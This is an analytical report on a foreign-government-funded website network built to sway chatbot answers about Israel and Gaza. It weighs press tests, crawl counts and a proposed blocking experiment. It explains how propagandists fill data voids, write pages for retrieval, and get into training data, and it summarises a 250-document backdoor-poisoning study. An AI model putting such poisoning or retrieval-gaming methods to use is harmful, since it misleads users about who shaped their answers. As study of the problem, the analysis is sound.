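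Most of the gap probably comes from the questions. NewsGuard chose 15 false claims because the network had spread them, and it gave the chatbots three prompts about each claim. One was neutral, one assumed the claim was true, and one asked the chatbot to write something promoting it. A chatbot that writes a false news story on request counts as repeating the claim, even if it would have answered an ordinary question accurately. The results are therefore a poor estimate of how often ordinary users receive propaganda, though the method is a reasonable test of how easily propagandists can misuse chatbots.

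Alyukov and colleagues included some of NewsGuard's subjects, and the results were mild. Their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, records no references to Pravda sites when chatbots were asked whether Ukraine's president had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. UTS (2025), an article from the University of Technology Sydney, describes an informal test in November 2025 in which ChatGPT and Copilot called the same claim false and linked to fact-checkers. The timing may have helped, since NewsGuard's audit had drawn a lot of attention to the claims, and pages debunking them give chatbots better sources to find.

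The two studies differ less on how often chatbots linked to the Pravda network than on how often they repeated its claims. NewsGuard found links to Pravda articles in 56 of 450 answers, or 12 percent, while the later study found references to Pravda sites in 8 percent. Repetition is also harder to attribute to the network, because its sites only copy other material and a chatbot could have learned the same claim from Russian state media. NewsGuard made this point when it warned that blocking every Pravda site would not remove the claims.

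Alyukov and colleagues concluded that data voids, rather than successful manipulation, explain the Pravda references. This convincingly explains how chatbots came to cite the pages, but it doesn't rule out manipulation, because a publisher can look for voids and fill them on purpose. Lawfare, an American national security publication, describes how propagandists can do this by repeating unusual terms across many fringe sites until a search for those terms finds little else.

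### The Hanover Institute

Piro, which made the Hanover Institute's site, also looks for gaps. Its co-founder Daniel Rosenberg said its service starts by finding where a client's story is "thin, inconsistent, or missing", according to 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*. Two Havas invoices show $900,000 for developing the project and another $100,000 for two months of work.

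Software probably wrote most of the institute's 124 reports from August 2026, the subject of Wullman's *124 reports in nine days* (2026). 404 Media ran three of the articles through Pangram, an AI-text detector, which classified everything except the bibliographies as AI-written. The copy of Hanover Institute's *Do Large Language Models Have Racial Bias?* (2026) that Piro filed on August 7 is dated June 25, so some of the reports may be older than August, or Piro may have backdated them.

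Some of the institute's headlines are questions, such as "Is There a Policy of Starvation in Gaza?" and "Why Is Israel Seen as the Aggressor?" The site has an llms.txt file, a plain-text guide that helps language models read a website. The articles cite real sources but don't link to them, so a reader has to look up each one.

One of the reports, Hanover Institute's *Do the Rothschilds Control the World’s Banks?* (2026), undermines the case for the project by showing that ChatGPT needed no correction on at least one subject. The report put 20 questions about an old antisemitic conspiracy theory to ChatGPT, which rejected the theory every time. The same searches on Reddit, a discussion site, found about seven posts or comments supporting the theory for each one against it.

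Politico found that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited the Hanover institute's articles in answers about Gaza, anti-Zionism and antisemitism, according to Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper. But Novara Media's *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF* says that Piro ran the tests behind this finding. If that is right, the evidence is weaker, because the results make a service that Piro sells look successful. Novara Media put similar questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity, and none of them used Hanover as a source.

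Both results could be accurate, because chatbots' sources change so much from one run to the next. The answers change too. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated questions that could be answered yes, no or mixed, between 9 and 28 percent of the answers switched category within a day, depending on the system and its settings. A handful of questions is enough to show that chatbots sometimes cite Hanover, but too few to measure how often.

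If the citations that Politico reported are genuine, two major chatbots cited a site within weeks of its launch, by the middle of August.

### What carries over to the Clock Tower network

Of the network's techniques, the research most strongly supports writing pages around likely questions. Fact Signal's article on permanent control of Gaza has a question as its title, and the Allyvia article on military cooperation answers one in its first paragraph. Chen and Koudas's results suggest that Allyvia's approach should work better with ChatGPT. The research gives much less support to the lists of takeaways and the many subheadings.

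Well-sourced text did better in both Market Brew's simulation and Aggarwal and colleagues' 2023 experiment, perhaps because both used artificial systems in which the testers probably controlled which pages were competing. Later experiments with different measures or a real search step mostly did not show the same benefit.

Chen and Koudas found that pages with at least one link from another website had 39 percent more citations than other pages of the same site, with the difference mainly in Gemini. They couldn't tell whether the links caused the difference. If they did, Fact Signal's careless links to Paxpoint and Cognitura could help those sites get cited, even though the links are useless to readers. A search engine that recognized the sites as one publisher's work could ignore the links.

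Allyvia's newness makes ChatGPT less likely to cite it. Among websites at the same position in the search results, ChatGPT was more likely to cite those that its model could already name without searching. Allyvia began publishing in late 2025, so the model is unlikely to be able to name it. Allyvia also faces much stronger competition than a page about broadband prices, because every major news organization covers Gaza.

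NewsGuard's Pravda audits counted false claims, but much of the Clock Tower network's material is opinion or a selective account of true facts. A chatbot could adopt Allyvia's whole argument about the value of the alliance without saying anything that such an audit would record as false. The Pravda network is also far larger, with millions of copied articles compared with the Clock Tower network's hundreds of original ones.

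Hanover is the closest comparison, because it has the same client, covers many of the same subjects and apparently reached ChatGPT and Perplexity. But it published more than 100 question-and-answer reports almost at once, while Clock Tower X spread its posts over many months and wrote some of them about basketball and archaeology. Only tests of the Clock Tower sites can show whether chatbots use them. The first tests had mixed results. Perplexity cited Allyvia in Drop Site's test, but ChatGPT cited none of the sites when Axios searched with wording taken from one of them.

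## What happened when reporters questioned live chatbots

Between March and July 2026, three news outlets published tests of whether chatbots would cite the Clock Tower network. The Washington Examiner and Axios found no citations, but Drop Site found that three chatbots cited it.

| Published | Chatbots | Question | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude | Prompts that the newspaper did not print | No network site cited | Washington Examiner |
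| April 25, 2026 | ChatGPT | A search about Israel and Hamas, in language from one of the sites | No network site cited | Axios |
| July 28, 2026 | Perplexity | "Is it beneficial for the US to enhance military cooperation with Israel?" | "Yes", with Allyvia as the top source | Quincy Institute |
| July 28, 2026 | Gemini, Copilot, Perplexity | The benefits of technological cooperation between the US and Israel | Network sites among the sources | NoonPost |

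According to Ynet, The Wall Street Journal also reported in July that chatbots had sometimes given users links to Allyvia. That account doesn't name the chatbots or the questions, so it gives little indication of how often this happens.

Tests published in August mostly covered other targets, including the Hanover Institute. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compared chatbots with ordinary web search and concluded that the chatbots did "surprisingly well".

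### Why the results differ

The Washington Examiner's reporters were trying to get a citation, so their failure is more informative than a casual search. But the newspaper doesn't report how many prompts they used. If they tried 20 and none led to a citation, the real rate for such prompts could still be almost 14 percent, because at that rate 20 failures in a row would happen about one time in 20. Axios described a single search, which would have a 90 percent chance of finding nothing even if ChatGPT cited the network in one of every ten such answers.

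A positive result can make citations seem more common than they are. Suppose a chatbot cites the network in 5 percent of its answers on a subject. A reporter who asks 20 questions has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one citation, and that answer is more newsworthy than the others. Perplexity's reply to Drop Site shows that it can cite Allyvia. Estimating how often it does so would require a full list of questions and results, including the answers that didn't cite the site.

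The choice of chatbot probably explains much of the difference. Neither of the earlier tests included Perplexity or Copilot, two of the three chatbots in which Drop Site found network sites. Perplexity is built around web search, so almost any of its answers could cite a given page, while ChatGPT doesn't always search the web. Only Gemini produced both outcomes, citing no network site when the Washington Examiner questioned it in March but doing so when Drop Site did in July.

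ChatGPT and Claude did not cite the network in answer to a general question in any of these tests. This is notable for ChatGPT because Clock Tower X promised results in "GPT conversations" in its contract.

The questions were also very different. Axios searched for information about Israel and Hamas, which every large news organization covers. Borrowing a site's language should have helped the site appear, but ChatGPT writes its own search queries, so the borrowed words may never have reached a search engine. Drop Site asked about the benefits of military cooperation, which is Allyvia's main subject. A question so close to a site's specialty is a good test of whether the site can appear at all, but not of how often ordinary users see it.

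Slow indexing is a weaker explanation, because Clock Tower X had been publishing for about five months by March, long enough for search engines to index its pages. A site's reputation takes longer to build, but news coverage can speed this up. Axios named Paxpoint and Fact Signal in April, and any article that linked to them, even a critical one, could have helped their ranking.

NewsGuard's audits show that chatbots also change over time. In May 2025, Claude gave false information in response to 3 of 45 prompts about claims from Russia's Pravda network, and cited none of the network's sites in those responses. In a later audit, Claude repeated a claim that a Pravda site had promoted, treating a fabricated report as a real one from the French magazine Le Point. Claude's clean result in March 2026 is therefore weak evidence about its answers in July.

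The differences in chatbot and wording are enough to explain the whole pattern. The network may also have become easier to find between March and July, but the tests can't show this because the reporters didn't ask the same chatbots the same questions at different times.

### Is the campaign "working"?

Drop Site based its headline claim that the campaign is working on the opinion of disinformation experts. According to the version on the Quincy Institute's website, the experts had reviewed Drop Site's own analysis of chatbot queries and training data. Their review is a useful check on Drop Site's reasoning, but it isn't a separate set of tests. The training data and the questions Drop Site asked chatbots without web search are evidence about whether models have learned from the pages, while its other queries are evidence about web retrieval.

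Drop Site also concluded that tens of millions of Americans were "increasingly likely to receive answers manipulated by Parscale". To show an increase, someone would have to ask the same questions over several months and find more citations each time. "Tens of millions" is the number of Americans who use chatbots, and many of them may never ask one about military cooperation with Israel.

AI companies make a similar objection to press tests. A representative of one company told NPR that the queries NPR and NewsGuard had used were "rare" and unlike normal use. A spokesperson for DuckDuckGo, a search company that also offers AI answers, made much the same criticism. The objection is fair, but only the companies know how often people ask each question, and they could publish the figures.

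The claim of manipulation is the hardest to prove. Perplexity cited an Allyvia page, but it might have given the same answer without it. Military cooperation with Israel has been American policy under both parties for decades, and plenty of other pages recommend it, including the Heritage Foundation's report. Without Allyvia, Perplexity's search would probably have returned some of those pages instead.

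The answer's source is harder to trace because the answer was so short. If Perplexity had repeated Allyvia's $48 billion figure, reporters could have checked which other pages contained it, but a "Yes" could have come from any page. Allyvia's place at the top of the source list is also weak evidence that the answer came from its page, because a system may list pages in the order its search ranked them, regardless of how much each contributed to the answer.

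The answer was still poor, because people disagree about whether the cooperation benefits the United States, and a user who saw only "Yes" wouldn't learn why. But Perplexity might answer yes-or-no questions just as bluntly when no government has an interest in them.

The network's more unusual claims would be easier to trace. If a chatbot cited only Allyvia when stating as fact that the United States is building a nuclear power plant in Israel, the claim would almost certainly have come from Allyvia's article. But few people are likely to ask about the plant.

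Parscale's team and its critics agree that the campaign is succeeding. The team, which has a commercial reason to say so, told Axios that it was "seeing success". Cleveland-Stout, who wrote the Drop Site article, considers that success a danger to the public. He told The Guardian (*Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel sought to game*, 2026) that Parscale was influencing chatbots but that the efforts were "not changing the polls, which is what Israel actually cares about".

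Polls can't show whether the campaign works either. In February 2026 Gallup found for the first time that Americans sympathized more with Palestinians than with Israelis, with 36 percent siding with Israel. That figure might have been lower without the campaign. News of the wars in Gaza and Iran reaches far more Americans than Allyvia does, so a small effect from chatbots wouldn't show up in a national poll.

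### The FARA label in chatbots' answers

Drop Site also asked five chatbots for the latest news from Paxpoint, to test whether they tell users who is behind a site. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini mentioned the Israeli connection, while Perplexity and Copilot did not, according to the report credited to the Quincy Institute.

The question made the connection relatively easy to find. A chatbot given a site's name may open the site's pages, where the label is, or search for information about it. By July such a search could also have found news coverage, since Axios had named Paxpoint three months earlier. Someone who asks about peace in Gaza doesn't name Paxpoint, so the chatbot is less likely to look into who owns the site. Ordinary users would therefore probably get worse results than three successes out of five. When Perplexity cited Allyvia in its answer about military cooperation, it did not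 indicate that a foreign government had paid for the site, according to YAC News.

The label can disappear at several points before a chatbot answers. The wording Clock Tower X filed on July 28 is two short sentences, repeated on every page. Software that prepares pages for a search index often removes menus, footers and other repeated text, because it rarely helps anyone looking for information. Even if the label stays in the index, the system is unlikely to select it for the model, because a legal notice has almost nothing in common with a question about military cooperation.

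Even a model that receives the label may leave it out as secondary to the user's question. The chatbot then shows a link with the name "Allyvia" or the article's title, neither of which identifies Israel's government as the publisher.

News coverage can partly replace the label. When The Guardian asked ChatGPT in August for new research from the Hanover Institute, it linked to four reports but warned of "significant controversy over who funds it and why it exists". It also linked to the Quincy Institute's reporting on the site. A site that no reporter has investigated wouldn't get such a warning.

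FARA very probably doesn't require AI companies to pass the label on, because it defines an agent as someone who acts at the order or request of a foreign client, or under its direction or control. A company whose search system picks up a public web page isn't acting for Israel in any of these ways. That could change if Israel paid the company to promote the pages, or if the company agreed to promote them at Israel's request.

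Clock Tower X itself must make the label conspicuous. It could argue that the label already is, since anyone who opens a page can find it. A critic could reply that the firm writes these pages for chatbots that pass on extracts, so it must know that many people will never see a label outside the article's text. The firm could solve most of the problem by naming its client in the first sentence of each article and again near any list of takeaways. The law doesn't clearly require this, and doing so would probably make the articles less persuasive.

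AI companies could also add the information themselves. Clock Tower X's filings name its brands, so a company could list the sites and show a short note beside any link to them. YouTube has labelled videos from government-funded broadcasters in a similar way since 2018. Someone would have to update the list regularly, because Israel's contractors keep launching new sites.

Perplexity representative Beejoli Shah told Drop Site that the company gives people answers with citations and links so that they can read the original text and reach their own conclusions, Correio do Brasil reported. This is a reasonable defence of showing sources, and Perplexity's link did lead to a page with the label, but the label only helps users who click. Cleveland-Stout, who said that Perplexity gave him a similar answer about Hanover, asked The Guardian, "how many people are doing that?" A user who reads only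 the answer has no particular reason to suspect that Allyvia needs checking.

Anthropic's reply to the Washington Examiner in March was mainly that it tries to make low-quality sources less likely to reach users. That should help with sites that publish obvious falsehoods. It is less clear how Anthropic would treat a lawful, labelled article that argues a government's case with selected facts. Some users may want to read such an article, provided they know who paid for it.

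Google declined to comment to the same newspaper, and OpenAI didn't respond.

### A test that could settle the matter

To find out whether the sites change chatbots' answers, researchers would have to compare answers given with and without access to the sites. NoonPost suggested asking the same question under similar conditions in many sessions, with a source available and then blocked.

Researchers can block a site without a company's cooperation, because Perplexity and Anthropic both let developers exclude chosen websites from a search. Other pages then take the site's place in the results, so researchers can see what the chatbot would have answered if the site didn't exist. The developer versions can behave differently from the ordinary apps, so researchers should also run some of the questions in the apps. This test would measure only web retrieval, because blocking a site doesn't remove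 anything the model has already learned from it.

People who have never seen the network's articles should write the questions, so that the wording doesn't favour its titles. Each question needs many new sessions, with the two settings tested in random order on the same days. Otherwise a change in the news or the chatbot could be mistaken for an effect of the sites.

The people who score the answers shouldn't know which setting produced them, so someone must first remove the links and site names. The scorers would record whether each answer favours the Israeli government's position and whether it contains false statements. At least two people should score every answer, ideally with different views on Israel, because they may disagree about what is favourable.

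Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers ask one chatbot 200 neutral questions, ten times each with the sites allowed and ten times each with the sites blocked. With the sites allowed, the chatbot cites the network in 60 of 2,000 answers, and all 60 come from the same ten questions. They then ask each of those ten questions 100 more times in each setting.

| Invented example | Answers favouring Israel's position, sites allowed | Answers favouring Israel's position, sites blocked | Difference |
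|---|---|---|---|
| 200 questions, 10 times each | 640 of 2,000 (32%) | 620 of 2,000 (31%) | 1 point |
| 10 questions, 100 times each | 450 of 1,000 (45%) | 360 of 1,000 (36%) | 9 points |

Over all 200 questions, the difference is 1 percentage point, with a margin of error of about 3 points, so it could easily be due to chance. For the ten questions, the difference is 9 points, with a margin of about 4, so the sites almost certainly do affect those answers.

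Suppose that when the network's sites are available, the chatbot cites them in 600 of its 1,000 answers to the ten questions, but only 90 more answers favour Israel's position than when the sites are blocked. On balance, the sites changed the verdict in about 15 percent of the answers that cited them. In the rest, the chatbot would have reached the same verdict from other pages.

The effect on ten questions also shrinks to less than half a percentage point when averaged over all 200. A reporter could find a citation on the first try by asking one of those ten, or find none after many tries with the other 190.

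Researchers have already run citation studies of about this size. In October and November 2025, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that supports Israel, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini roughly 180 questions on three conflicts, including the one between Israel and Hamas. Its report, *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), examined which sources the chatbots directed users to. The Clock Tower sites had only just begun publishing, so it was too early to learn much about them.

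Scoring the answers would take more work than the questions. The two rounds in the example produce 6,000 answers. If two people each spent a minute on every answer, they would need 200 hours in total. A language model could do some of the scoring if people checked a sample of its decisions.

Blocking a different site, such as the Heritage Foundation's, in a third group of sessions would also help. If that changed the answers just as much, Allyvia would have no more influence than an ordinary advocacy group's website. Readers might still object to a foreign government having that influence, especially without a visible label.

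The researchers should keep their questions private until the test is over, because a published question can soon stop being a fair test. The company representative who called NPR's queries rare also said that some of the answers had already been updated. Drop Site's question about military cooperation may already have this problem. Repeating new questions on the same subjects every month would show whether the network's influence was growing.

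## Whether the pages have entered AI training data

Cleveland-Stout told The Guardian that getting text into training data is "the more concerning and potentially more effective thing", compared with publishing sites and hoping that chatbots cite them. He is concerned partly because users can't check the source of what a model has learned. Whether the method is more effective depends on how much of the network's text enters a model's training data, and how much other text on the same subject the data contains.

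### The count of 912 captures

Common Crawl copied pages from the Clock Tower network 912 times between January and June 2026, according to a Drop Site count that NoonPost reports. Paxpoint accounted for 220 of these copies, Allyvia for 158, Fact Signal for 108, Cognitura for 106 and the other sites for the remaining 320.

Drop Site had Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's models, query Common Crawl's monthly snapshots and count how often the sites appeared. According to Correio do Brasil, its reporters then checked a sample by hand. A model can write a faulty query or misreport the results, but the method is reasonable because Common Crawl publishes an index of each monthly release, so anyone who knows the sites' addresses can repeat the count.

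The 912 captures almost certainly represent far fewer than 912 articles, because the crawler can copy the same page again in later months. If it copied each page three times, the captures would cover 304 pages. Some of these would be home pages, lists of posts or privacy policies. A simple search of the index also returns records of redirects and missing pages unless the searcher excludes them.

The number of appearances seems to be growing. The Guardian reported 294 appearances by seven Clock Tower X sites in the July index, almost twice the average of 152 a month for January to June. Part of the increase may come from a difference in counting, since Drop Site describes ten sites and The Guardian seven. The Hanover Institute wasn't in the July index because it published its reports after that crawl closed.

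### How Common Crawl chooses pages

Common Crawl can't copy the whole web, so its crawler has to prioritize. Common Crawl says it uses two measures to do this, harmonic centrality and PageRank. Both are calculated from links between sites, not from visitor traffic.

Harmonic centrality measures how close a site is to the rest of the web. For every other site, Common Crawl finds the smallest number of links needed to get from that site to the one being scored. A site one link away adds 1 to the score, a site two links away adds 1/2, and a site four links away adds 1/4. PageRank, which Google's founders invented, gives a site more weight if the sites that link to it also have high weight.

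The network's links to its own sister sites therefore help only a little. If ten sites all link to one another, the links raise each site's score by 9. A link from a well-known newspaper adds far more. If a million sites are within three links of a newspaper that links to Allyvia, they are within four links of Allyvia and together add at least 250,000 to its score. Journalists who link to the sites to expose them may do more to get them crawled than Clock Tower X's own links.

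A publisher can also make a site easier to copy. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's disinformation research group, examined how Russia's Pravda network got into Common Crawl. It attributed this partly to Pravda's robots.txt file, which tells crawlers where they may go, and its sitemap, a directory of links. Together they make it quick to collect pages from the whole site. Search engine optimization normally includes both files, and Clock Tower X's first contract required this optimization every month.

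A page's presence in the archive is not evidence of its quality. The Mozilla Foundation (2024) notes that Common Crawl deliberately keeps material such as hate speech because researchers may want to study it. Many better sources are missing because Facebook, the New York Times and a growing number of other sites block the crawler from most or all of their pages. Newspapers that block it keep their reporting on Gaza out of the archive. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) concludes that this uneven blocking may skew training data towards low-quality or polarized content.

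### The captures as a share of the archive

The monthly crawls of early 2026 hold roughly 2.1 to 2.3 billion pages each. Using the middle of that range:

6 crawls × 2.2 billion pages = 13.2 billion captures

13.2 billion ÷ 912 captures ≈ 14.5 million

The network therefore accounts for about one capture in 14 million. Common Crawl's general description of its work gives a higher figure of about three billion pages per crawl, which would make the share one in 20 million. In July, when the network had 294 captures, its share was about one in 7.5 million. A copy of Drop Site's article credited to the Quincy Institute concedes that the captures are "a drop in the bucket".

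However, most of the archive has nothing to do with Israel, and unrelated pages won't affect a model's answers about Gaza. A better comparison is with other pages on the same subject, but nobody has published a count of those. If one capture in 10,000 concerned Israel or Gaza, the six crawls would contain 1.32 million such captures, and the network's share of them would be about one in 1,450. Its share would be larger on a narrower subject, such as what the United States gains from military cooperation with Israel. Its pages would still be a small minority of the text on any subject that newspapers, governments and campaigners write about regularly.

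### From the archive to a model

Common Crawl supplies raw material, and a developer has to do a lot of work on it before training a model.

The developer must first extract the text. Common Crawl offers a plain-text version of each page, but many developers instead run the raw page through software designed to keep the article and discard menus and footers. This extraction could remove the FARA label, as could processing for a search index.

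Developers then filter out spam, pornography and pages in unwanted languages, and often score the rest for quality. These scores mostly reflect how a page is written, because software can't easily check whether its claims are true. Fact Signal's articles use complete sentences, headings and a measured tone, so they would probably pass more easily than most web pages.

Some developers also filter by political origin. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on an open model for European languages, describes how the model's developers filtered Russian-language pages on subjects where Russian law suppresses dissent. They argued that the state's view dominates such pages because other views are illegal, and that a model trained on them would absorb one side. Excluding the Clock Tower network would be easier, because a developer would have to block only about a dozen addresses.

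Developers also remove duplicates, so the number of captures may exceed the number of copies in the training data. If a developer compares all the monthly crawls with one another, three copies of an Allyvia article become one. The AI company Hugging Face built FineWeb, a public training dataset, from Common Crawl and removed duplicates within each monthly crawl but not between crawls, so an article could appear in it several times. For C4, an older dataset, Google deleted repeated three-sentence passages, even from pages that were otherwise different.

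Finally, each company decides how much of each source to use. This is where the best-known statistic about Common Crawl goes wrong. Correio do Brasil calls the archive the backbone of the AI industry and says it accounts for 80 percent of the tokens of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 gives these figures:

| Source | Tokens available | Share of tokens available | Weight in training |
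|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, after filtering | 410 billion | 82% | 60% |
| Pages that Reddit users had linked to | 19 billion | 4% | 22% |
| Two collections of books | 67 billion | 13% | 16% |
| English Wikipedia | 3 billion | 1% | 3% |

Common Crawl supplied about 80 percent of the text that OpenAI prepared for GPT-3, but only 60 percent of the text used in training. OpenAI trained the model on 300 billion tokens, about 180 billion of them from Common Crawl, and left more than half of the text it had prepared from the archive unused. It went through Wikipedia about 3.4 times, so a sentence in Wikipedia had nearly eight times as much weight as a sentence from an ordinary web page.

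OpenAI also filtered heavily, keeping 570 gigabytes of the 45 terabytes of compressed Common Crawl text it started with, a little over 1 percent. If the network's pages survived at that average rate, about 12 of the 912 captures would remain. They would probably do better than average, for the reasons above, but a captured page is clearly far from certain to be used to train a model.

GPT-3 is more than six years old, and the leading companies now publish much less about their training data. They describe it broadly as a mixture of public web pages, licensed material, text from users and contractors, and text written by other models. They don't publish lists of websites with the weight given to each. The count in Common Crawl could therefore be higher or lower than the number of pages a company used. A company might have dropped every page from the network, or its own crawler might have collected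 pages that Common Crawl missed, perhaps as early as October 2025.

After the main training, companies train their models further on examples of good and bad replies, and many try to make them present several sides of a political dispute. This could weaken a slant a model had picked up from web pages, but it wouldn't necessarily correct a false statement of fact.

### Questions asked without a web search

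Drop Site also looked for signs of the network in the models themselves by asking chatbots questions that didn't appear to trigger a web search and checking whether the answers contained the network's information. NoonPost reports that the signs were strongest in Gemini and Copilot, with some in Perplexity and none in ChatGPT or Claude.

This test can mislead because an answer that appears to come from the model's memory may have come from a web search. A chatbot's app can search the web, or reuse the results of an earlier search, without showing any links.

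Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity, the three chatbots that showed traces of the network, had also used its sites as sources when Drop Site asked about technological cooperation. ChatGPT and Claude showed no traces and hadn't cited the network in answer to a general question. Hidden searches would produce exactly this match. Training could produce it too, for instance if Google trained Gemini on pages it had collected for its search engine, but it is a less natural explanation for Copilot and Perplexity. Copilot has long relied on OpenAI's models, the same family that ChatGPT uses. If it still did in July, the two chatbots would have learned from much the same text, and Copilot's use of Bing would be the most likely reason for their different results.

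The captures that Drop Site counted date from January 2026 at the earliest, so a chatbot that reporters tested in July could have learned from them only if its developer had collected text that year, then trained and released the model within a few months. This is possible, but the chatbot could have found the pages much sooner through a web search.

An answer that resembles a Paxpoint article isn't evidence that the model learned from Paxpoint, because it might also have learned the same arguments elsewhere. Israel's government and its supporters were saying long before October 2025 that Hamas hides among civilians and that the alliance benefits the United States.

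A better test would rule out web search. Developers' versions of many models let the user turn it off completely, and anyone with enough computing power can run a downloadable model on a machine with no internet connection. Researchers could then ask about something only the network has published, such as what Paxpoint is or how a distinctive sentence from one of its articles ends. They should also put the same questions to an older version of the model whose training text predates the network, because if it gives the same answers, the network can't be the cause.

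### The 250-document study

Drop Site bases its argument that a small number of pages might be enough on a study from October 2025. A copy of the article credited to the Quincy Institute cites Anthropic's finding that about 250 malicious documents can create a "backdoor" in a language model of any size. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model receives a particular signal.

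Anthropic carried out the study with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The researchers made each malicious document by taking the opening of an ordinary one and adding a trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, followed by several hundred random tokens. They then trained models from scratch on normal text with some of these documents mixed in, to test whether the trigger would make the models produce gibberish.

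The researchers tested models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, which are the internal numbers that training adjusts. With 100 malicious documents the attack wasn't reliable, but with 250 it worked at every size. The largest model had learned from more than 20 times as much normal text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of its training tokens. This was surprising because many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

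The study is a good reason not to dismiss the Clock Tower captures just because they are a tiny share of the archive, but it doesn't show that 912 captures, or 250 articles, could change a model's answers about Gaza.

The trigger appeared nowhere in the normal text, so the malicious documents were the model's only evidence about what follows it, and adding more text about other things didn't contradict them. By contrast, the word "Gaza" appears in an enormous number of documents, most of which have nothing to do with Clock Tower X, and a few hundred articles defending Israel's conduct would have to compete with all the others.

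The backdoored models also wrote normally unless someone typed the trigger. Clock Tower X would need to shift answers in a consistent direction on ordinary questions that users phrase in their own words, which is much harder than making a model write nonsense in response to a trigger. Anthropic said it was unclear whether the result would hold for larger models or more complicated behaviour. The leading commercial models are thought to be far larger than 13 billion parameters, so "whatever its size" goes beyond what the researchers tested.

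The researchers also put every malicious document directly into the training data. A real publisher has to get its pages past the filters and can't be sure which pages any company will use.

The study is most relevant to terms that hardly anyone else uses. Little had probably been written about a fact-checking site called Fact Signal before the network existed, so a few hundred pages on which the site describes itself as exposing propaganda might well lead a model to describe it the same way. The same could happen with Allyvia's claim about an American nuclear plant in Israel, if few other pages mention the project. This is the training equivalent of a data void, though few people are likely to ask about such topics.

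### State media in training data

Research on state media is closer to the Clock Tower X case because it concerns political opinions rather than gibberish. In the most thorough work, *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues ran six studies and concluded that governments' control of the media already affects what models write by shaping the text the models learn from.

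*State media control influences large language models* began with a search for Chinese state media in a training dataset, according to a summary of the paper. The team compared about 189 million Chinese-language documents from CulturaX, a public dataset derived from Common Crawl, with news articles that Chinese authorities had scripted for newspapers. They looked for shared sequences of five words and found substantial overlap in about 3.1 million documents, or 1.6 percent. CulturaX's makers had already cleaned and filtered the text, so ordinary quality filters had not removed the state's material.

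The researchers also tested commercial models for memorized phrases, because overlap doesn't show that a model learned anything. The models reproduced distinctive phrases from state media more often than phrases from other documents. To test for cause and effect, the researchers trained an open model further on state media, and its answers about China's leaders and institutions became more favourable. This is the strongest evidence that political text in training can shift the opinions a model expresses as well as the facts it states.

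When Waight and colleagues asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and English, the Chinese answers were more positive about China's institutions and leaders. The Princeton School of Public and International Affairs (2026) describes a wider test in the languages of 37 countries, where the models' answers tended to favour governments more in the languages of countries with less press freedom. Both results are consistent with the training experiment, but many things differ between countries, so the 37-country comparison alone couldn't establish the cause.

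These results make it more plausible that a government could influence chatbots through training data, but the Clock Tower network is far from the conditions in which researchers have found an effect. Scripted Chinese state media made up about one document in 60 in the Chinese part of CulturaX, while the network accounted for one capture in 14 million in Common Crawl. The CulturaX figure covers one language after cleaning, and the Common Crawl figure covers the whole archive before cleaning. They aren't directly comparable, but no reasonable adjustment would close a gap of more than 200,000 times.

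State media can be even more prominent in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) collected 118 million state media articles in 114 languages and measured their share of the web data used for language models. The share reached 17.8 percent in Uyghur, the language of a mostly Muslim people in western China.

In Waight and colleagues' research, China's influence comes largely from its power over what others publish, including newspapers that must print the same scripted articles. Clock Tower X can only add pages, and it publishes in English, which has more text online than any other language and where no government can suppress competing views. To approach a similar share of the text on even a single subject, such as military aid, it would probably need many more articles or other websites willing to copy its existing ones.
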